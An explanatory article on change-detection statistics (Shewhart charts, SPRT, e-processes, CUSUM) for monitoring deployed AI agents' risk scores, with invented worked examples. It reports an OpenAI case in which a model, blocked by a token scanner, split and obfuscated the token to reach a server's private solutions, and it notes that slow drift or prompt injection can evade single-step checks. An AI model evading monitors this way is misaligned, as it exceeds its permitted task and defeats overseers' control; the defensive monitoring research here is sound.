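# Change-detection methods for monitoring the risk scores of deployed AI agents

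## Why watch the sequence of an agent's risk scores and not each score alone?

Change detection is a branch of statistics that deals with data arriving one after another from a process that changes at an unknown time. The aim is to detect the change quickly without raising too many false alarms. Walter Shewhart worked on this problem at Bell Labs in the 1920s, for the manufacture of telephone equipment. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) lists later uses, including the detection of machine failures, epidemics and computer network intrusions. Change detection has only recently been applied to AI agents.

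An agent here is a language model that acts in steps, using tools, on behalf of a user or organisation. An agent fixing a software bug, for example, opens files, runs commands, reads the output and chooses its next step, perhaps hundreds of times without anyone watching. A monitor can give each step a risk score, a number for how suspicious or harmful the step looks. A simple rule that stops the agent whenever one score exceeds a fixed limit catches flagrant misconduct but does badly against an agent whose steps all look slightly worse than usual. For that case, statisticians have methods that accumulate evidence over many scores: the sequential probability ratio test, CUSUM (cumulative sum) and the EWMA (exponentially weighted moving average) chart.

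### Judges and streams

A judge is whatever produces the score. The simplest is a hand-written rule, such as one that scores a command 1 if it deletes a whole directory and scores everything else 0. A classifier is a model trained on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text. A probe is far smaller and reads the monitored model's activations, the numbers that model already computes as it processes text, so it adds almost no computation. A language-model judge reads the text and a set of written instructions, then returns a verdict or a grade. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) compared several of these on prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. The best probes performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro did as judges, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

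Change detection needs a score for every step, so the cost of scoring matters. Developers often save money with a cascade, in which a cheap judge scores everything and an expensive one scores only what looks doubtful. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade tested at Anthropic that sent about 10% of traffic to the more expensive classifier. The expensive judge's scores are better, but they exist only for steps the cheap judge flagged, so the unbroken sequence has to come from the cheap judge.

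A stream is the ordered sequence of scores from one unit, and the operator chooses the unit. Scores can come once per conversational turn, tool call or finished task, and the operator can keep a separate stream for each agent, pool all the conversations of one account, or pool a whole fleet of agents. This choice affects which changes the operator can detect. If an attacker takes over one agent in a hundred and its average score rises by one standard deviation, the fleet's average rises by only a hundredth of a standard deviation, while the agent's own stream shows the full increase. A model update that slightly raises every agent's scores is hard to see in any single short run but clear in the pooled data.

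### What developers disclose

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which single-step checks fell short. During one task, an internal model built to work alone for very long periods tried to recover other systems' private solutions from an evaluation server. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an authentication token. The model then split the token into two fragments, obfuscated them and reassembled them at runtime, so that the token never appeared in one piece. Each step could look acceptable on its own, even though the sequence led to an outcome nobody would have approved.

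OpenAI paused internal access and built several safeguards, including a monitor that reads the entire trajectory, meaning the record of the session so far. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI then replayed a small set of environments in which the model had earlier misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and that the misses were all of low severity. This evidence is encouraging but thin, because OpenAI gives no counts and acknowledges that a replay does not always reproduce the original behaviour. Its post describes what the monitor looks for and what it can do, but does not mention a statistical rule, a score, a threshold or a false-alarm rate.

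A language model that reads the whole trajectory can connect the two halves of a split token, even if each half looks ordinary on its own. A running total of step-by-step scores would miss the token in that case, because the total grows only if the judge scores each half somewhat higher than ordinary work. The two approaches can be combined by having the judge reread the record after each step and add its latest score to the monitored sequence.

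Google DeepMind and Anthropic have published explicit rules for combining scores across tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. One probe that Kramár and colleagues tested takes a moving average of the scores along a prompt and keeps the highest value. Another averages over windows of ten tokens. They report that their findings informed the misuse probes now running in Gemini. Cunningham and colleagues train their probe on averages over a sliding window, so that an abnormal score on one token does not get a whole exchange flagged. Change detection over actions has the same aim, but neither paper follows an agent from one action to the next.

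### Drift, sudden shifts and the terms for measuring detection

Scores can depart from normal gradually (drift) or abruptly (a sudden shift). Prompt injection usually causes a sudden shift, because the agent reads instructions that an attacker planted in a web page, email or file and starts following them at the next step. A poisoned memory is a hostile or false note in the store that an agent keeps between sessions, and its effect may appear only when the agent retrieves the note, long after the attack. A model update, or a tool that starts returning different data, can also move the scores suddenly. New users tend to cause drift as the mix of requests changes over weeks, and a patient attacker can cause it on purpose by escalating in small steps.

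Several of these causes are not malicious. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, lists changing prompts, users, retrieval sources and model versions, as well as adversarial use, as reasons a deployed system may stop behaving as it did before release. RAND's *Recording Agent and Model Activity, Tool Invocation, and Prompt Chains* includes subtle degradation through model drift among the challenges of agent monitoring. An alarm therefore means that the scores have changed, but someone still has to investigate the cause.

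Xie also gives the general form of such an alarm. Each completed interaction yields a score Z, and after every new score the monitor computes a detection statistic W from all the scores so far. The alarm time is

τ = the first t at which W(Z₁, …, Zₜ) > b

where b is a threshold. The methods differ in how they compute W.

The baseline is the distribution of scores while the agent behaves normally. In the simplest case it is a mean and a standard deviation, which the operator estimates from a period believed to be clean. The change point is the unknown time at which the distribution departs from the baseline, and an alarm before it is a false alarm. Veeravalli and Banerjee explain that the probability of a false alarm is not well defined when the change point is a fixed unknown, so they measure the average time to a false alarm when nothing has changed. This is the average run length (ARL0),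 and its reciprocal is the false-alarm rate. With an ARL0 of 370 scores, an agent that makes 1,000 scored tool calls a day would trigger between two and three false alarms daily.

Detection delay is the number of observations between the change point and the alarm. Conventions differ by one; here the first changed score counts, so an alarm on that score has a delay of 1. Because delay depends on where the change falls, theorists tend to quote a worst case. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) describes two versions. Gary Lorden's assumes the least favourable change point and the least favourable scores before it. Moshe Pollak's also assumes the least favourable change point but averages over the scores, so it is less pessimistic. Because delay is counted in observations, its length in time depends on how often scores arrive. A delay of sixty observations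 lasts one second at sixty scores a second and about two months at one a day.

Raising the CUSUM threshold increases ARL0, the average time to a false alarm, but also increases the delay in detecting a real change. Xie and colleagues illustrate this with simulated data whose mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500, a change too small to see by eye. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM raised the alarm 60 observations after the change. A threshold of 1 would have detected the change sooner, but it raised a false alarm at observation 112.

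### The Shewhart chart

Shewhart's chart is the formal version of judging each score alone. The monitor standardises the newest score by subtracting the baseline mean and dividing by the baseline standard deviation:

z = (score − mean) / standard deviation

and raises an alarm if z lies above 3 or below −3. Earlier scores play no part. If the scores are independent and follow a normal distribution, about 0.27% of them fall outside those limits while nothing has changed, which gives an ARL0 of 370.

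Xie and colleagues cite a proof that, for a given false-alarm rate, the chart maximises the chance of detecting a change at the moment it occurs. An agent that goes from routine file edits to copying out passwords should produce a score high enough for any chart to detect. The chart is much slower to detect small changes. According to the textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, it needs 2 scores on average to detect a rise of three standard deviations and 6.3 for a rise of two. It needs 44 for a rise of one standard deviation and 155 for a rise of half of one, by which time many agent runs will have ended.

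### Sixteen invented scores

An invented example illustrates the difficulty. A judge scores an agent's actions between 0 and 1, and in normal work the scores have a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.05. After the eighth action the mean rises by one standard deviation to 0.15, so the change point is action 9. We can run several methods on these same scores.

| Action | Risk score | Standardised score | State |
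|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.115 | 0.3 | normal |
| 2 | 0.060 | −0.8 | normal |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.5 | normal |
| 4 | 0.090 | −0.2 | normal |
| 5 | 0.155 | 1.1 | normal |
| 6 | 0.050 | −1.0 | normal |
| 7 | 0.105 | 0.1 | normal |
| 8 | 0.080 | −0.4 | normal |
| 9 | 0.170 | 1.4 | changed |
| 10 | 0.130 | 0.6 | changed |
| 11 | 0.195 | 1.9 | changed |
| 12 | 0.140 | 0.8 | changed |
| 13 | 0.175 | 1.5 | changed |
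| 14 | 0.115 | 0.3 | changed |
| 15 | 0.205 | 2.1 | changed |
| 16 | 0.160 | 1.2 | changed |

The Shewhart chart's upper limit is 0.10 + 3 × 0.05 = 0.25, and its lower limit is −0.05, which no score can reach. The highest score in the stream, at action 15, is 0.205, or 2.1 standard deviations above the mean, so the chart never raises an alarm.

This result is likely because, after a rise of one standard deviation in the mean, a normally distributed score has only about a 2.3% chance of passing the upper limit. The chart therefore raises no alarm during eight changed scores roughly 83% of the time. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* gives a similar example with simulated measurements, seven from the baseline and then eight with the mean about 1.3 standard deviations higher. All fifteen fall within the limits, and the highest comes before the change.

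Taken together, however, the scores do show a change. The first eight standardised scores in the table average −0.05 and the last eight average 1.2. Eight independent scores from the baseline would average that much fewer than three times in ten thousand. This calculation splits the stream between actions 8 and 9, but in live monitoring the right place to split is unknown. CUSUM solves this problem.

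If the limit is lowered to two standard deviations, the chart does raise an alarm at action 15, a delay of seven actions. But if only high scores count, normal work would then set off a false alarm about once every 44 actions, compared with once every 741 at three standard deviations. Another old remedy is to add a rule about runs, such as an alarm after seven scores in a row above the mean. That also raises an alarm at action 15, but *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* warns that such rules sharply reduce the average number of observations between false alarms (ARL0). Both remedies also waste information, because the lower limit still looks at one score at a time and the run rule treats a score of 0.3 exactly like a score of 2.1.

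## What can a sequential probability ratio test decide about an agent's run?

The sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) uses the exact size of every score. It adds up the evidence as scores arrive and stops once the total favours one of two hypotheses strongly enough. Wald (1945) introduced the test in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. Factory inspectors used it early on for quality control, because it let them accept or reject a batch after a few items if the evidence was already clear.

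### Adding up the evidence

The operator first states two hypotheses. In the running example, the baseline hypothesis is that the standardised scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The alternative differs only in having a mean of 1. Each hypothesis gives every possible score z a probability density, p₀(z) under the baseline and p₁(z) under the alternative. The likelihood ratio p₁(z)/p₀(z) is how many times as probable the score is under the alternative as under the baseline. It is about 5 for a score of 2.1 and about 0.22 for a score of −1.0.

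If the scores are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which is easier to track:

L = log(p₁(z₁)/p₀(z₁)) + … + log(p₁(zₜ)/p₀(zₜ))

For these two normal distributions, each term simplifies to z²/2 − (z − 1)²/2 = z − 0.5. A score of 0.5, halfway between the two means, therefore leaves the sum unchanged. On average the sum falls by 0.5 per score while the agent behaves normally and rises by 0.5 per score under the alternative.

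The operator also chooses two error rates: α, the probability of an alarm when the baseline is true, and β, the probability of accepting the baseline when the alternative is true. After each score, the test does one of three things:

- if L ≥ log((1−β)/α), it stops with an alarm
- if L ≤ log(β/(1−α)), it stops and accepts the baseline
- otherwise, it takes another score

If the test raises an alarm when the likelihood ratio reaches A, every stream that ends in an alarm is at least A times as probable under the alternative as under the baseline. The probability of an alarm is therefore also at least A times as high under the alternative. That probability is 1−β under the alternative and α under the baseline, so A can be at most (1−β)/α. The same reasoning shows that the lower boundary must be at least β/(1−α). Wald set the boundaries at these two limits. With α = 0.01 and β = 0.05, their logarithms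 are 4.55 and −2.99.

These boundaries would give exactly the chosen error rates if the sum always landed on a boundary. In practice the sum moves in jumps and usually lands a little beyond, which is called overshoot. *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot* (Fischer and Ramdas, 2024) explains that one of the two error rates can therefore exceed its target, although the two rates together cannot exceed α + β. The false-alarm rate can reach α/(1−β), which here is 1.05% instead of 1%. An operator who needs both error rates to stay within their targets can use likelihood ratios of 1/α and β as the boundaries. Their logarithms are only slightly different, at 4.61 and −3.00.

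### How much faster the test is

*Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (Wald and Wolfowitz, 1948) proved that no test with equal or lower error rates needs fewer observations on average than the SPRT, under either hypothesis. In the running example, a fixed-size test needs 16 scores for a 1% false-alarm rate and a 5% miss rate. For the SPRT, dividing the average final sum by the average step gives an average of about 6 scores under the baseline and about 8 under the alternative. Overshoot adds roughly one more in each case.

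The proof assumes that the scores are independent draws from a single distribution and that each hypothesis gives an exact probability density for every score. An agent's run may violate both assumptions. An agent working through a suspicious-looking file is likely to produce several high scores together, and the operator rarely knows how far an attack would raise the scores. If the true rise is half a standard deviation, the sum does not drift up or down on average. The test then takes about 14 scores on average, ignoring overshoot, and raises an alarm in only about 40% of runs.

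### The test on the sixteen scores

The table shows the test applied to the invented stream. It continues past the point where the test stops because the later rows are useful for a version of the test without a lower boundary.

| Action | Standardised score | Added to the sum | Running sum | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.82 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −1.3 | −1.5 | 0.22 |
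| 3 | 0.5 | 0.0 | −1.5 | 0.22 |
| 4 | −0.2 | −0.7 | −2.2 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 0.6 | −1.6 | 0.20 |
| 6 | −1.0 | −1.5 | −3.1 | 0.045 |
| 7 | 0.1 | −0.4 | −3.5 | 0.030 |
| 8 | −0.4 | −0.9 | −4.4 | 0.012 |
| 9 | 1.4 | 0.9 | −3.5 | 0.030 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −3.4 | 0.033 |
| 11 | 1.9 | 1.4 | −2.0 | 0.14 |
| 12 | 0.8 | 0.3 | −1.7 | 0.18 |
| 13 | 1.5 | 1.0 | −0.7 | 0.50 |
| 14 | 0.3 | −0.2 | −0.9 | 0.41 |
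| 15 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| 16 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 4.1 |

At action 6 the sum reaches −3.1, below the lower boundary of −2.99. The test accepts the baseline and stops, so the operator treats the agent as safe. That decision is correct for the first six scores, but the change comes at action 9, after the test has ended. The 5% miss rate, β, does not cover this failure because it is the probability of accepting the baseline when the alternative has been true since the first score.

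The SPRT therefore suits a question that has one answer for the whole run, such as whether an agent started the session with a poisoned memory that raises all its scores. When an attacker takes over halfway through, neither hypothesis describes the whole stream. A test started at action 9 would have raised an alarm at action 15, but the operator would not have known to start it then. Detecting a change during the run requires another method, such as CUSUM, which in effect keeps restarting the test.

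### Testing before release

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) uses the SPRT to decide whether a new version of an agent performs worse than it should, which is a question with one answer. Each observation is a complete run of a test task, which either passes or fails. Separate runs of the same task are much closer to independent than successive actions within one run.

Cost is the main reason to stop early. Bhardwaj describes a suite of 50 test scenarios with 100 runs each. At $5 to $15 a run for a complex agent, one check of the suite would cost $25,000 to $75,000.

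In Bhardwaj's worked case, the agent should pass 90% of runs and the alternative is a pass rate of 80%, with α = 0.05 and β = 0.10. Each pass lowers the sum by 0.118 and each failure raises it by 0.693, so one failure cancels out about six passes. The test accepts the agent if the sum reaches −2.25 and rejects it if the sum reaches 2.89. It would therefore accept an agent that passed its first 20 runs and reject one that failed its first five.

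Bhardwaj says a fixed-sample test needs about 109 runs, while the SPRT needs an average of 52 if the agent still passes 90% of the time and 34 if its pass rate has dropped to 80%. But the paper's own formulas give about 190 runs for the fixed-sample test and 54 for the SPRT at either pass rate. The 190 figure is for comparing two versions with fresh runs of each. Comparing one version with a fixed pass rate takes about 100 runs, so the SPRT could realistically save about half of them, but not the 69% that Bhardwaj claims for an agent whose pass rate has dropped to 80%.

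Bhardwaj also reports that experiments with real models needed 78% fewer trials, which is close to the reduction expected for an agent that almost never fails. All of this testing happens before release, when developers can run the agent again whenever the evidence is unclear. A monitor on a deployed agent can use only the scores that the agent's real work produces.

### Keeping only the upper boundary

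Accepting the baseline has little use in live monitoring because it switches the monitor off. The operator can remove the lower boundary by setting β to zero. The test then continues until it raises an alarm or the run ends, and the upper boundary becomes a likelihood ratio of 1/α.

This threshold limits false alarms however many times the operator checks it. Suppose the agent is behaving normally. The next score multiplies the likelihood ratio by p₁(z)/p₀(z), and the average of that factor under the baseline is

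∫ (p₁(z)/p₀(z)) p₀(z) dz = ∫ p₁(z) dz = 1

The expected next value is therefore equal to the current value. A process with this property is a martingale, and this one starts at 1 and can never be negative. Ville's inequality, which dates from 1939, says that for any such process

P(the ratio is ever 1/α or more) ≤ α

*Hypothesis testing with e-values* describes Ville's inequality as an extension of Markov's inequality that makes the same bound hold at all moments at once, rather than at a single moment.

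A gambling comparison from *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) helps explain the result. In a sequence of fair bets, the chance of ever doubling your money is at most one half. By the same rule, the chance of ever multiplying it by 100 is at most 1%. The likelihood ratio equals the money held by a gambler who starts with one dollar and reinvests everything on each score, at odds that are fair while the agent behaves normally.

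An ordinary significance test keeps its stated error rate only if the sample size is fixed in advance. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022), in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, note that statisticians have warned since at least the 1940s against sampling until a result looks significant. An operator who ran an ordinary 1% test after every action would make the same mistake.

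In the invented stream, the gambler has just over one cent left after the eight normal scores. The eight changed scores bring the fortune back to $4.06, but an alarm at α = 0.01 requires $100. Since each changed score adds 0.5 to the sum on average, reaching $100 would take another six or seven. The problem gets worse in longer runs. After 200 normal actions the sum is about −100 on average, and it would take roughly 200 changed actions just to bring it back to zero.

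### E-processes

The likelihood ratio is the simplest example of an e-process, a running measure of evidence whose chance of ever reaching 1/α is at most α when nothing has changed. An e-process is never negative, and its expected value under the baseline is at most 1 whenever the operator decides to stop. The baseline can include many distributions, such as when normal work varies from user to user. Ramdas and colleagues describe the e-process in that case as the smallest fortune among many gamblers, each betting against a different distribution in the baseline.

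E-processes also help when the size of the change is unknown. The gambler can divide the starting dollar among bets on several alternatives, and the total is still an e-process. Splitting it equally between rises of 0.5, 1 and 2 standard deviations gives $6.31 after sixteen scores, while betting only on a rise of 1 gives $4.06. The bet on the smallest rise does well here because the scores average 0.59 over the whole stream, including the normal part.

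The scores need not be independent either. Ramdas and colleagues show that the likelihood ratio remains a martingale for dependent scores if each density is conditioned on the earlier scores, but those densities are difficult to know.

Overshoot makes the 1/α threshold slightly stricter than necessary. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) gives an example of a nominal 5% test that falsely rejects 3.2% of the time, and derives lower thresholds that remain valid. Fischer and Ramdas keep the threshold and enlarge each new likelihood ratio as far as the false-alarm guarantee permits. Their version never stops later than the original, but the operator must fix α in advance and know how the ratio behaves under the baseline.

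### E-valuator: learning the ratio from past runs

The densities of real judge scores are rarely known, so *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) estimates the likelihood ratio from past runs with known outcomes. The goal is to predict whether an agent will give a correct final answer, so successful runs are the baseline and failed runs are the alternative. The judge scores the run after every action, usually with an estimated probability of success, so a low score suggests the run will fail.

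For each step, Sadhuka and colleagues train a small logistic regression classifier on all the scores up to that point. The classifier estimates the probability that the run will fail, and Bayes' rule converts this into a likelihood ratio:

ratio = (P(failure | scores) / P(success | scores)) × (P(success) / P(failure))

If 60% of past runs succeeded and the classifier gives a run an 80% chance of failure, the ratio is 4 × 1.5 = 6. Because the classifier takes the whole sequence of scores as input, the method does not require the scores to be independent.

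An estimated ratio may not be a true martingale, so Ville's inequality no longer guarantees the threshold 1/α. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore use half of the labelled runs to train the classifiers and the other half to set the threshold. They record the highest ratio each successful run in the second half reached, then choose a threshold that few successful runs would exceed. A margin based on the binomial distribution allows for the limited number of runs.

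The experiments used three sets of mathematics problems (GSM8k, MATH and AIME) and three question-answering sets (HotpotQA, MedQA and MMLU-Pro). The agents were two tool-using systems, Aviary and OctoTools, and the model Claude Sonnet 4 reasoning step by step. Claude Haiku 3.5 judged the two tool-using systems, and a model trained to grade reasoning steps judged Claude Sonnet 4. For each dataset, the researchers calibrated on 20% of the runs and tested on the rest, repeating this over 50 random splits.

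E-valuator kept the average false-alarm rate within the chosen limit on all six datasets. The results for HotpotQA, with a limit of 0.4, show how it compares with simpler rules:

| Rule | Successful runs wrongly flagged | Failed runs flagged (power) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge score, alarm below 0.4 | 60% | 84% |
| Judge score with a threshold set from past runs | 12% | 36% |
| Estimated ratio with a randomised Ville threshold | 41% | 84% |
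| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

The second and fourth rows use the same procedure to set the threshold, so the gain in power from 36% to 78% comes from replacing the latest score with the estimated ratio. The randomised Ville rule uses a threshold of 1/α until the last step, then a randomly lowered one. It slightly exceeded the limit here and also failed on MATH, MMLU-Pro and AIME, probably because of errors in the estimated ratios.

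Even when the judge's scores are converted into accurate probabilities, a rule that flags runs with a low chance of success can still stop many that would succeed. Sadhuka and colleagues give an example, worked through here with 20,000 runs. The judge gives 19,800 of them a 0.5% chance of success and the other 200 a 50% chance, and both estimates are exactly right. About 99 runs in the large group and 100 in the small one would succeed. A rule that flags every run with a chance below 1% therefore stops about half of the runs that would succeed.

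E-valuator also tends to stop failing runs sooner. On MATH, with a false-alarm limit of 0.3, it needed 5.5 steps on average, while every alternative needed at least 6.8. Stopping those runs early cut the agent's token use to 84% of the original, but it also lowered the share of problems answered correctly from 57% to 49%. Many of the MATH alarms came after the first action. Sadhuka and colleagues take this to mean that the first action matters a great deal, but the judge's scores may instead reflect how hard the problem was.

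The judges were weak. Given one successful and one failed run, they scored the successful run higher only 59% to 70% of the time, depending on the dataset. A better judge should raise the power.

The false-alarm limits in these examples are far too high for most security monitoring, where stopping 31% of good runs would be unacceptable. Lower limits require more successful runs to set the threshold. With the paper's settings, a 5% limit requires at least 116 and a 1% limit requires at least 765. With fewer, the procedure never raises an alarm. The false-alarm limit is guaranteed only if new runs resemble the runs used to set the threshold, and a model update or a change in users could make them differ.

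Sadhuka and colleagues mention detecting unsafe or harmful runs only as a future use. To do this, the operator would need labelled examples of harmful runs to train the classifiers. The monitor might miss a new kind of attack if it produced a pattern of scores unlike those in the examples. The false-alarm guarantee would still hold, because it depends only on harmless runs.

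## How does CUSUM detect a change at an unknown time?

E. S. Page, a statistician at the University of Cambridge, published CUSUM in 1954, nine years after Wald introduced the SPRT. The method keeps one running number, C, which starts at zero. After each standardised score z, the monitor computes

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

and raises an alarm if Cₜ reaches the threshold h. The allowance k is the amount by which a score must exceed the normal mean before it counts as evidence of a change. Scores above k push the sum up and scores below k pull it down, but never below zero.

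### From the likelihood ratio to the recursion

Suppose the operator knew that any change had to come at action 9. The scores before action 9 would then be irrelevant, because they have the same distribution whether or not the change happens. The evidence would be the sum of the log-likelihood ratios from action 9 onwards. The operator doesn't know the starting point, so CUSUM considers all of them and keeps the largest sum:

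Wₜ = max over s of [ℓ(zₛ) + … + ℓ(zₜ)], where ℓ(z) = log(p₁(z)/p₀(z))

*Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) derives CUSUM as a likelihood ratio maximised over the unknown change point. In this derivation, an empty sum, equal to zero, represents the possibility that nothing has changed yet.

This seems to require a growing list of sums, one for each possible start. But a new score adds the same amount to every sum on the list, so their order never changes and only the leader matters. The one new competitor is the empty sum. The whole list therefore reduces to

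Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + ℓ(zₜ))

The same argument explains why resetting the sum to zero never delays an alarm. If the leading sum falls below zero, a new sum that starts at zero with the next score is already higher. Both then receive the same increments, so the old sum always stays lower.

The SPRT's sum, which was not reset, had reached only 0.7 by action 15. CUSUM measures how far the same sum has risen above its lowest point, −4.4 at action 8, so its value at action 15 is 5.1.

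CUSUM is also equivalent to starting a new SPRT at every action, each with only an upper boundary, and raising an alarm when any of them reaches it. Lorden (1971) used this equivalence to extend the SPRT's false-alarm guarantee to CUSUM. If each test has a probability of at most α of ever raising a false alarm, the mean time to the first false alarm among all of them is at least 1/α. A threshold of log γ on W therefore guarantees an ARL0 of at least γ. This lower bound is conservative. For a threshold of 4, it is only 55 observations, while David Siegmund's approximation gives an ARL0 of about 338 for the normal scores in the running example.

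### Why the allowance is half the shift

For normal scores with a standard deviation of 1 whose mean rises from 0 to δ, the log-likelihood ratio is

ℓ(z) = z²/2 − (z − δ)²/2 = δ(z − δ/2)

Dividing every increment by δ changes only the units of the threshold and leaves z − δ/2, which is Page's increment with k = δ/2. This allowance is halfway between the two means, so normal scores lower the sum by δ/2 on average and changed scores raise it by the same amount.

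In the running example, δ is 1, so k is 0.5. An operator working with the raw risk scores would subtract 0.125, the midpoint between 0.10 and 0.15, from each score and set the threshold at 0.20 instead of 4.

### The alarm at action 15

The table shows the CUSUM for the sixteen scores with k = 0.5 and h = 4. The last column shows the sum without the allowance k, for later comparison.

| Action | Standardised score | Score minus 0.5 | CUSUM, k = 0.5 | CUSUM, k = 0 |
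|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −1.3 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | −0.2 | −0.7 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| 6 | −1.0 | −1.5 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 7 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 8 | −0.4 | −0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 9 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| 11 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 4.0 |
| 12 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 4.8 |
| 13 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 3.7 | 6.3 |
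| 14 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 3.5 | 6.6 |
| 15 | 2.1 | 1.6 | 5.1 | 8.7 |
| 16 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 5.8 | 9.9 |

One high score at action 5 raises the sum briefly, and the next score returns it to zero. The sum stays above zero from action 9 and reaches 5.1 at action 15, so the alarm comes on the seventh changed score, close to the average of about eight for a rise of this size. The Shewhart chart with its limit at two standard deviations was just as fast, but gives a false alarm about every 44 normal actions, compared with about every 338 for CUSUM.

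The last zero before the alarm gives an estimate of when the change happened. Here the last zero is at action 8, so the estimated change is at action 9, which is correct. An investigator can start there, for instance by checking the web page or email the agent read just before that action.

The sum also gives an estimate of the new mean. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* adds the allowance to the sum's average increase per score since it was last zero. Here that gives 0.5 + 5.1/7 = 1.23 standard deviations, or a risk score of 0.161, compared with a true mean of 0.15. Estimates made when the alarm sounds tend to be too high because high scores trigger the alarm.

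Dating the change by the sum's last zero can place it too early when a few high scores precede the change. In the simulated example from the same chapter, the mean rises at observation 8 and the alarm comes at observation 12, but the sum was last at zero at observation 1. The rule would date the change to observation 2, six observations too early. The estimated rise is also too small, at 1.04 standard deviations instead of 1.3, because the average includes six observations from before the change.

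### What Lorden and Moustakides proved

The optimality results compare CUSUM with every other rule that uses only the scores seen so far. They assume that the scores are independent and follow one known distribution before the change and another known distribution after it. Among rules with an ARL0 of at least γ, the best is the one that minimises Lorden's worst-case average delay, which is the average delay for the least favourable change point and the least favourable scores before it.

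Lorden proved that as γ grows, the smallest possible worst-case delay approaches

log γ / I

where I is the average log-likelihood ratio per changed score, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. CUSUM with a threshold of log γ achieves this rate. Fifteen years later, Moustakides (1986), in *Optimal Stopping Times for Detecting Changes in Distributions*, proved that the optimality is exact. For every γ, if the threshold makes ARL0 equal to γ, no rule that meets the constraint has a smaller worst-case delay than CUSUM. Xie and colleagues note that the exact result concerns a slightly modified recursion, in which the sum can be negative for one step before it resets. With a positive threshold, both versions raise their alarms at the same time.

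CUSUM's detection delay is longest when the change occurs while the sum is at zero, because a positive sum is already closer to the alarm threshold. *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) points out that this worst-case delay is the same at every change point. The delay for a change at the first observation is therefore the only one that needs to be calculated.

Lorden's formula describes how delay grows with γ, but it can be quite inaccurate for short run lengths. In the running example, I is 0.5 and ARL0 is 338, so the formula gives a delay of log 338 / 0.5 = 11.6 observations, while the actual worst-case average is about 8.3.

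Other criteria can favour other methods. According to Bartroff and Tartakovsky, no rule minimises the average delay at every change point at once. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, which adds up the likelihood ratios for all possible starts instead of keeping the largest, tends to be faster than CUSUM when the change comes late and slower when it comes early. Its recursion is just as simple:

Rₜ = (1 + Rₜ₋₁) × p₁(zₜ)/p₀(zₜ)

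A threshold of γ on R guarantees an ARL0 of at least γ. On the sixteen scores, R reaches 488 at action 15, so with a threshold of 338 it would raise an alarm at the same action as CUSUM.

### Risk scores are usually not log-likelihood ratios

Both theorems apply only if the increments are true log-likelihood ratios, up to a constant positive factor. The standardised scores in the running example meet this condition because they are normal and the change moves only their mean, but real risk scores may not. For example, if scores of 0.6 and 0.9 are each ten times as common during an attack as in normal work, they are equally strong evidence of an attack, but CUSUM on raw scores gives more weight to the 0.9.

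Log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)) for a judge's estimated probability p that an action is harmful, come closer. If the probabilities are accurate for a data set in which a share π of the actions was harmful, the Bayes' rule conversion from E-valuator becomes, in logarithms,

log-odds = log-likelihood ratio + log(π/(1 − π))

If the numbers of harmful and harmless actions were equal, the last term is zero and the operator can use the log-odds directly in CUSUM. If only 1% of the actions were harmful, each log-odds value is 4.6 too low and the operator must add 4.6 to it. The equation does not hold if the judge is overconfident or if its harmful examples differ from the real attack.

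Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, calculates the cost of using the wrong score. If Y is the increment, the delay for a high threshold is approximately

log(ARL0) / (ω × average Y after the change)

where ω is the positive number that makes the average of exp(ωY) equal to 1 on normal data. The denominator is the rate at which the score gathers evidence. Itkin proves that this rate can never exceed the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It equals the divergence only when the score is a linear function of the log-likelihood ratio and the allowance makes the increment proportional to that ratio.

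Itkin tested several detectors on 2,700 texts generated by language models, 943 of which contained a hallucination (a claim that annotators judged unfounded). The goal was to raise an alarm soon after the first hallucinated token, with an ARL0 of 100 tokens. A CUSUM that assumed normal distributions for 33 text features had a delay of about 41 tokens. A simple classifier that used each token alone had a delay of 31, so accumulating the wrong likelihood ratio was slower than not accumulating evidence. A CUSUM on the log-odds of a recurrent network, which carries information forward from earlier tokens, had a delay of 11.5.

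These delays cover only the hallucinations that the detectors caught, and the recurrent CUSUM caught 24% of all hallucinations. Accumulation explains only part of its speed. A better classifier that still classified each token separately had a delay of 17.9 tokens, and adding CUSUM to it cut the delay by another 4.5 tokens.

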